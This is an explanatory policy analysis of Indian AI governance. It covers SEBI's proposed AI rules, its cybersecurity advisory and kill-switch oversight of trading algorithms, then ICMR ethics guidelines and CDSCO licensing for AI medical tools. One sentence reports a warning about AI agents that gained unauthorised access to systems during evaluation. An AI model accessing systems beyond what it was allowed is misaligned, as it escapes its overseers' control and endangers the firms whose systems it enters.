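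The list of provisions for this tier seems to contain a mistake. It refers to paragraph 5.1(n), but section 5.1 ends at (m). It also omits independent audits and includes the paragraph that asks for AI to be sensitive to diverse cultural backgrounds, which is a poor fit for a cybersecurity tool. SEBI probably deleted a paragraph while drafting and did not update the letters. If each letter after (a) moves back by one, the tier includes supervision of vendors, independent audits and compliance with the law, which makes far more sense. Firms need to know which version SEBI intends because audits are among the more expensive duties.

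The boundary is also difficult to apply. SEBI lists surveillance among the uses subject to lighter rules, but a broker's surveillance model may flag a customer as a suspected manipulator and lead the broker to block the account. If the model wrongly flags people from one region more often, it harms them directly, yet the fairness principle does not apply. Conversely, "advisory and support services" are among the uses that affect customers, so a chatbot that only helps people reset their passwords could face the full set of rules.

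A firm that trades only with its own money has no customers, so its trading AI seems to belong in the lighter tier, yet the paper names algorithmic trading as an example of a use that affects customers. If that AI fails, it can disrupt prices for everyone. A test that considered harm to the market as well as to customers would put it in the stricter tier. SEBI may be moving in this direction, since *SEBI’s Gift For Stock Brokers* (Rana, 2026) reported in October that the final guidelines would base safeguards on the level of risk.

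### Herding and shared suppliers

Some risks in the paper arise when many firms use AI in the same way. One is herding, in which traders act alike at the same time. If many funds use similar models and data, the same news may prompt them all to sell, and the falling price may trigger further sales. Each fund's model could pass all its own tests and still contribute to a crash.

SEBI suggested that exchanges monitor for herding and that firms use a variety of models and data. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *SEBI's consultation paper and the winds of AI governance*, another law firm's commentary, also named varied models, audits and monitoring as the remedies. Monitoring is more promising than varied models. A fund has little reason to choose a weaker model to add variety to the market, but an exchange can see orders from many firms and notice when they begin to move together.

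If many firms depend on a few AI suppliers, one outage or flaw could affect much of the market. SEBI suggested that firms report the names of their AI vendors so that it could see where reliance was growing. It could then designate dominant vendors as critical and monitor their resilience. This would partly fill the gap in the oversight of model developers, but the paper does not explain what power SEBI would have over a developer it does not regulate, especially one abroad. Neither SEBI nor the RBI has a seat on the AIGEG, so they would have to agree on a common approach to shared vendors some other way.

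These controls are in an annex that firms "may refer" to, so they would be optional even if SEBI adopted the paper unchanged. The annex also covers fake news and deepfakes that move prices, models that no one can explain, models that fail or run out of control, and firms that blame their AI to escape liability.

### The May 2026 advisory

SEBI acted faster on cybersecurity. On 5 May 2026 it issued its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection*, which responds to systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. These systems can quickly find large numbers of software flaws, which firms can repair or attackers can exploit. Because exchanges, brokers and depositories are closely connected, SEBI feared that a breach at one could spread to others.

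SEBI set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to share information about threats and devise a common response. An annex lists ten measures. Firms should install security updates immediately, use AI tools where possible to look for weaknesses, and let only approved systems connect to theirs. They also need a long-term plan for using AI to detect and counter attacks.

The document's legal force is ambiguous. SEBI calls it an advisory but issued it as a circular under its statutory powers, and parts of it use the word "shall". For example, eligible firms that have not joined the shared security monitoring centre set up by the two main exchanges "shall expedite" doing so. An August 2026 journal article from ICSI, the professional body for company secretaries, described the list as closer to an operational mandate than to guidance, and as a sign that SEBI meant to enforce the principles of its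 2025 paper. The description of the list as a mandate is persuasive. The inference about enforcement is less convincing, because the circular concerns attacks on firms' systems and adds nothing on biased models, unsuitable advice or disclosure to customers.

SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha*, a website for the securities industry, has since carried further warnings from CERT-In. An October notice was about AI agents that gained unauthorised access to systems while being evaluated, and a November notice described AI-driven attacks on financial firms.

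### Guidelines still to come

Pandey has promised the guidelines repeatedly. In June 2026 he said that SEBI would issue detailed guidelines, according to PDICAI's *Sebi to issue guidelines on responsible use of AI in capital markets* (2026). In August, News Arena India (2026) reported that they were due "shortly". By 24 October SEBI was finalising a tiered framework with data controls, kill switches and human oversight, and was exploring an AI sandbox, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026).

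On 14 November Pandey again said the guidelines would come soon. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) reports that they would cover disclosure, firms' accountability and a human in the loop for critical decisions. A week later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still described them as in preparation.

SEBI may have a good reason for the delay. K.V.R. Murty, a full-time member of its board, told a conference of exchanges on 19 November that AI now helps ordinary investors write their own trading algorithms, and that AI agents pursue a goal and can change how they trade as they learn. "So how do you approve a strategy that rewrites itself?" he asked, according to webindia123's *SEBI preparing guidelines for responsible AI use in capital markets* (2026). He said SEBI did not have every answer, but that every agent must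 be traceable and someone must be accountable for it. The 2025 paper does not mention agents. Its provisions on continuous monitoring would help with models that change after launch, but it has no procedure for reapproving them.

### An example: unsuitable advice from an app

Suppose a registered investment adviser offers an app that runs on a language model from a software company. A 62-year-old woman tells the app she needs her savings in two years to buy a flat. It recommends a fund that invests in small companies, whose shares can fall sharply. She invests 1 million rupees, the market drops, and she gets back 600,000.

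Under the rules in force, the adviser is responsible to SEBI for the model's recommendation because it is an output that the adviser deals with. SEBI's separate rules for investment advisers also require advice to suit the client. The adviser cannot shift responsibility to the model or the software company, and SEBI could suspend the adviser's registration.

To recover the 400,000 rupees, the investor would have to use the ordinary complaint procedures or go to court, because the AI regulations do not mention compensation. She would need to show that the fund was wrong for her when the app recommended it. Her loss alone would not prove this, since suitable investments also lose money. What she told the app about the flat would be strong evidence if the adviser had kept a record of the conversation.

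The proposed guidelines would help her most at this point, because the adviser would have to keep the app's inputs and outputs for five years. The adviser would also have told her beforehand that AI produced the advice and explained the app's limitations. Proper testing might have shown that the app recommended risky funds to people who needed their money soon. But the 2025 paper leaves complaints to the existing system and does not create a right to compensation.

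SEBI has not publicly defined a critical decision, so it is unclear whether a person would have checked the recommendation. The choice was critical for this investor, but the app would lose much of its cost advantage if a human adviser had to approve every recommendation. SEBI could instead require review when a product's risk conflicts with what the client has told the app, as it did here.

If the woman had asked a general-purpose chatbot the same question, SEBI's AI regulations would not have applied, because no regulated firm would have used the tool to serve her. Many investors already take advice from outside the regulated system. According to IANS, Pandey said in October that about six in ten rely on social media influencers for at least some decisions.

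### Human oversight in high-speed trading

A person can check a recommendation before a client acts on it, but cannot check each order from a high-speed trading algorithm. If an algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and a trader takes a quarter of a second to react, 250 orders have already gone out, and understanding the problem takes much longer. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* therefore suggest automatic controls for such trading. But SEBI has promised a human in the loop for critical decisions, and a single faulty order can be critical if it is large enough.

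SEBI's 2025 paper contains the same tension. For models that no one can explain, it suggests mandatory human review of AI outputs, which is impossible if each output is an order lasting a fraction of a second. For runaway models, it suggests circuit breakers, kill switches and a human either in the loop or "around" it. The paper does not define "around". A sensible reading is that the software makes the individual trades, while people set the limits, watch the system and intervene when something goes wrong.

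On that reading, the two positions are compatible. Before trading starts, a responsible person approves the algorithm and caps its order size, total exposure and losses. Software blocks any order that exceeds the caps. If losses reach the limit, the kill switch stops the algorithm automatically, and a person decides whether to restart it. The critical human decisions are then what limits to set and whether to restart, and both allow time for thought. SEBI's framework for retail algorithmic trading already provides some of the records this arrangement needs. According to ICSI, the framework requires audit trails and makes brokers responsible for the connections through which their clients' algorithms trade.

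Automatic controls have weaknesses. A kill switch can leave a firm with half of a paired trade, such as shares it has bought but not yet hedged, so someone must be ready to close the position. A limit may be too loose to offer much protection, or so tight that it stops a sound algorithm during a brief price swing. An agent that rewrites its strategy may also trade harmfully without breaching any limit, which is a reason to require fresh approval when its behaviour changes materially.

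Limits at individual firms also do little about herding. Murty described millions of investors whose agents run on similar models and all try to leave the market at once. Each order could be small and within its broker's limits. Only the exchange would see the whole pattern, and its circuit breaker could pause trading to give people time to find the cause. If the agents were still trying to sell when trading resumed, the pause would only have delayed the fall.

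## Indian Council of Medical Research: ethics guidelines for AI in health research

The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) is the government's main body for biomedical research. It runs research institutes, funds studies and writes ethical guidance. Unlike the RBI and SEBI, it does not license the organisations that use AI in its field, and it cannot fine them or shut them down. Medical products, including software, need approval from the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

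ICMR released its AI guidelines in March 2023, according to BioSpectrum's *ICMR updates ethical guidelines for application of AI in biomedical research* (2023). Eight of the 14 experts listed as members were current or former ICMR officials. The others included doctors and an executive of a medical imaging company, but nobody from CDSCO. ICMR's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) covers AI in patient care as well as in research. The document is guidance that, according to its opening page, developers, researchers, hospitals and funders "may" follow, although many of its clauses use "must".

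### The ten principles

| Principle | Developer | Researcher | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Leave room for people to supervise the system | Explain benefits and risks, and obtain consent without pressure | Tell patients when the doctor and the AI disagree, and let them reject the AI's advice |
| Safety and risk minimisation | Guard against misuse and cyberattacks | Test in the intended setting and across social groups | Watch for rare harms after introduction |
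| Trustworthiness | Make outputs explainable and disclose conflicts of interest | Show that results hold in varied clinical settings | Explain the tool's purpose and limits to patients |
| Data privacy | Prevent anyone from re-identifying patients | Obtain consent for sharing or reusing data | Obtain consent before running a predictive algorithm on a patient |
| Accountability and liability | Submit to audits and answer for design flaws | Involve health professionals throughout | Supervise the tool and answer for using it wrongly |
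| Data quality | Correct biases and demonstrate the correction | Use data that represent the target population | Test the tool at each new site |
| Accessibility, equity and inclusiveness | Design for local languages and varied users | Give people who supplied data access to the resulting tool | Provide the electricity, connectivity and skills it needs |
| Collaboration | Work with health professionals from the start | Obtain Health Ministry approval for international projects | Sign agreements that protect patients before sharing data |
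| Non-discrimination and fairness | Make decisions reversible and offer redress | Acknowledge and correct bias | Protect people who report problems |
| Validity | Update the tool in response to feedback | Validate it clinically and in the field | Report conflicting results to the developer |

ICMR addresses many of these duties to "all stakeholders", so sorting them into the three columns is partly a matter of interpretation. This vagueness matters most when a patient is injured. ICMR holds developers responsible for flaws in a tool and users responsible for implementing it badly, but it gives everyone involved the duty to compensate the patient. A hospital and a developer could each wait for the other to pay. SEBI avoids this problem by making the regulated firm solely responsible.

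Some of the demands are also hard to meet. If anyone alleges that a tool discriminates, the hospital must suspend it until the manufacturer shows a "competent authority" that it is free of bias. ICMR does not name the authority, and one unfounded complaint could halt a useful tool. Patients should also be able to withdraw their data at any time. Deleting a scan from a database is easy, but a model already trained on it may have to be retrained to remove its influence.

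The guidelines are also dated. They discuss chatbots but not large language models, and they predate the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which parliament passed in August 2023. ICMR promised to refine the guidelines periodically, yet CDSCO still referred readers to the 2023 version in July 2026.

### What an ethics committee checks

An ethics committee is a panel, usually at a hospital or research institute, that reviews research on people before it begins. Depending on the risk, the committee reviews a study at a full meeting, gives it a faster expedited review or exempts it. For AI studies, ICMR adds 15 topics to the eight that committees routinely consider, and supplies a 17-item checklist covering topics from funding to human supervision.

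The committee first looks at where the data came from. Researchers should document the sources of the data used to train the model and the data used to test it. If a hospital collected scans for treatment and a company now wants to use them to build a product, the committee should review that change of purpose. The committee also checks how the researchers will store, share and anonymise the data. Scans need careful anonymising because the patient's name may appear both in the file's metadata and on the image itself.

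Researchers normally need written consent from participants. They must explain the alternatives, including conventional care and no treatment, and say which parts of the procedure a person performs and which the AI performs. They should then ask participants to explain the study back to them, since a signature does not prove understanding. The ethics committee may waive consent if the study poses less than minimal risk and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. It may also waive consent for past records that researchers have anonymised, but they still need its approval to use them.

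Researchers should validate the model on data collected independently of the training set and compare its results with those of the best available diagnostic method. ICMR prefers prospective studies, which follow new patients, to tests on old records. It recommends two international standards for AI trials, SPIRIT-AI for planning them and CONSORT-AI for reporting them. To check for bias, the committee asks whether the data include the groups that will use the tool and whether the tool works equally well for all of them. Researchers may need to collect extra data from small or remote communities.

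These are the right questions, but ICMR sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how much performance may differ between groups. Much therefore depends on the committee's expertise. ICMR advises committees that often handle AI projects to consider adding data scientists, computer scientists and lawyers who know technology and medical law. Other committees can invite experts when needed. Members should receive training "occasionally", which is infrequent for a fast-moving field.

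There appears to be no published assessment of how well Indian committees handle AI studies, but ICMR has acknowledged wider problems. In a February 2026 notice on research at several sites, ICMR (2026) reported that separate reviews at each site led to duplicated work, inconsistent decisions and delays, and proposed a single review instead. This would suit AI studies, which often need data from many hospitals, though the committee would still have to consider how conditions differ between them. In a second draft, open for comment until 24 July, ICMR (2026) aimed to clarify monitoring, quality assurance and compensation in trials that are not meant to support a product's approval.

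In September 2026, WHO (2026), the United Nations' health agency, published recommendations on the ethics review of AI research. It warned that existing oversight may not fully address risks involving data, bias and accountability, according to Business Standard's *WHO calls for stronger ethics oversight of AI-related health research* (2026).

### What gives the guidelines force

The AI guidelines carry no penalties. ICMR states in the preamble that India's rules on new drugs and clinical trials gave legal status to earlier guidelines. The earlier guidelines it discusses include its own 2017 guidelines on general research ethics. The trial rules date from 2019, four years before the AI guidelines, so that legal status does not automatically extend to the AI guidelines.

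The AI guidelines repeatedly refer committees to the 2017 document, for instance on consent and types of review. A researcher who skips consent may therefore breach a standard with legal backing, while one who ignores an AI-specific recommendation, such as inviting a data scientist to the review, probably does not.

Research funding could be another way to enforce the guidelines. ICMR names funding agencies among the intended users, but the guidelines do not make compliance a condition of a grant. ICMR could add such a condition to its own grants, though it would not bind companies that pay for their own research. In practice, the guidelines have force mainly through ethics committees, which can stop a study from starting by withholding approval.

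### Where CDSCO takes over

CDSCO's powers come from the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which are binding. Medical devices, including software, came within the Act's definition of a "drug" in February 2020, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. CDSCO issued draft guidance on medical software in October 2025 and, according to the trade publication MedTech Spectrum (2026), the final version on 21 July 2026. The final *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains the existing rules and adds no new controls.

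Software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. CDSCO's examples include software that looks for disease in X-rays and AI that screens for cancer. Appointment systems and general fitness apps do not count. CDSCO judges the intended purpose from the label, instructions, website and advertising, so a disclaimer does not exempt a tool advertised for diagnosis. But the rules may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that its developer never presents as medical, even if doctors use it to interpret scans.

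The rules sort devices into four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). The class of standalone software depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output determines care. Software that diagnoses a critical condition falls in class D, and software that only informs decisions about a serious but less urgent condition falls in class A. State authorities license the domestic manufacture of class A and B devices, while CDSCO licenses the manufacture of class C and D devices and all imports. Some class A devices need only registration.

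The work of ICMR and CDSCO overlaps during research, when a study may need both an ethics committee's approval and CDSCO's permission. CDSCO refers readers to the ICMR guidelines for more detail on handling health data, but this does not make the guidelines binding.

In February 2026, the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare released a broader document, the *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), which calls for evaluation, risk categories and continuous monitoring. News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026) described it as a guidance framework. The ministry launched the strategy with BODH, a platform that tests AI models on varied health data without sharing the data. BODH could give ethics committees and hospitals evidence that does not come from the vendor, although a good result would not prove that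 a tool works in a particular hospital.

### An example: an AI tool for chest X-rays

Suppose a company has developed software that flags possible tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays but has no licence to sell it. A hospital agrees to try it on 5,000 stored X-rays. The ethics committee reviews the study and may waive consent if the hospital anonymises the images. The company needs a test licence, which allows it to make or import a small number of copies for evaluation. The software's results do not affect anyone's treatment at this stage.

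The hospital next wants to test the software on new patients and show doctors the results. If India has no comparable approved product, the software is an investigational device, and CDSCO must permit the clinical investigation. If India has one, the company can try to show that its software is substantially equivalent. A comparable product may well exist, since the Press Information Bureau reports that national health programmes already use AI to help frontline workers screen for TB. In either case, the ethics committee reviews the study, and patients must be free to choose an ordinary reading by a radiologist.

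After a successful study, the company must still obtain a manufacturing or import licence before the device can be used routinely. If the device was investigational, the company needs a separate permission before it can get the licence. The device's risk class depends on what the software does. If CDSCO considers the condition serious but not critical, a tool that helps doctors decide which patients to examine first would be in class B, and one that makes the diagnosis would be in class C.

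CDSCO also expects the company to disclose the demographic and geographic make-up of its data and to provide evidence on bias across groups relevant to India. A company that trained its model abroad must justify using it in India. But in its guidance, CDSCO states only that companies "may" supplement foreign performance evidence with tests on Indian patients, so a tool could have little local testing.

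The hospital's own checks therefore matter. Suppose the software detects 90% of people who have TB and clears 90% of those who do not. In a chest clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have TB, it finds 45 of them, misses five and wrongly flags 95 people who don't have it. At a screening camp where only 10 in 1,000 have TB, it finds nine and wrongly flags 99. About one in three flagged patients at the clinic has TB, compared with one in 12 at the camp, so the same software would need different follow-up arrangements in the two places.

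Under the ICMR guidelines, the hospital should test the software locally, train its staff, tell patients about the AI, note its role in their reports, and have another way to read X-rays if the software fails. However, the ethics committee oversees the research, and CDSCO's licence places duties mainly on the manufacturer or importer. Neither ICMR nor CDSCO routinely checks whether the hospital follows this advice once the software is in ordinary use.

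After launch, the company must monitor the software for drift, which can occur when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images. It must report suspected unexpected serious adverse events to the licensing authority within 15 days of learning of them. It also needs approval for major changes, such as adding lung cancer detection, but only has to notify the authority of a bug fix that does not affect safety or performance.

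The hospital's position would be less clear if it had written the software itself, only for its own patients, because CDSCO's guidance focuses on products for sale or distribution and sets out no separate route for tools built in-house.

### AI and prenatal sex selection

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* ask for a review of the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act because AI that reads medical images could reveal the sex of a foetus. The 1994 law bans prenatal sex determination and relies heavily on controlling clinics, ultrasound machines and the people who perform scans. But software can interpret a scan outside the clinic that performed it. A registered clinic could perform a lawful scan without disclosing the sex, and the family could later upload the image to an app that might reveal it.

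The ICMR guidelines call for controls against deliberate misuse, and an ethics committee could require a research team to block any output about the sex of a foetus. This review will not reach people who plan to break the law, because they will not submit their plans to a committee. ICMR has no power to search a clinic, remove an app or prosecute its developer. CDSCO has stronger powers, but its rules depend on how the manufacturer intends a product to be used, and a model sold to measure foetal growth might also identify sex.

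Research ethics is also poorly suited to preventing this harm, because it relies on informed consent and the parents may consent willingly or even request the information. ICMR wants developers to ensure that significant findings reach the patient, which is usually sensible, but this law requires clinics to withhold one finding. The restriction protects girls and society at large, whose interests a consent form does not represent.

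The review would need to establish whether the Act covers software that interprets an existing image, and whether liability falls on the developer, the distributor, the clinic or the person who uploads the scan. Lawmakers could require medical imaging products to suppress information about sex. This requirement would be practical for licensed products, but much harder to enforce against a model that anyone can download and modify, or an app run from abroad.
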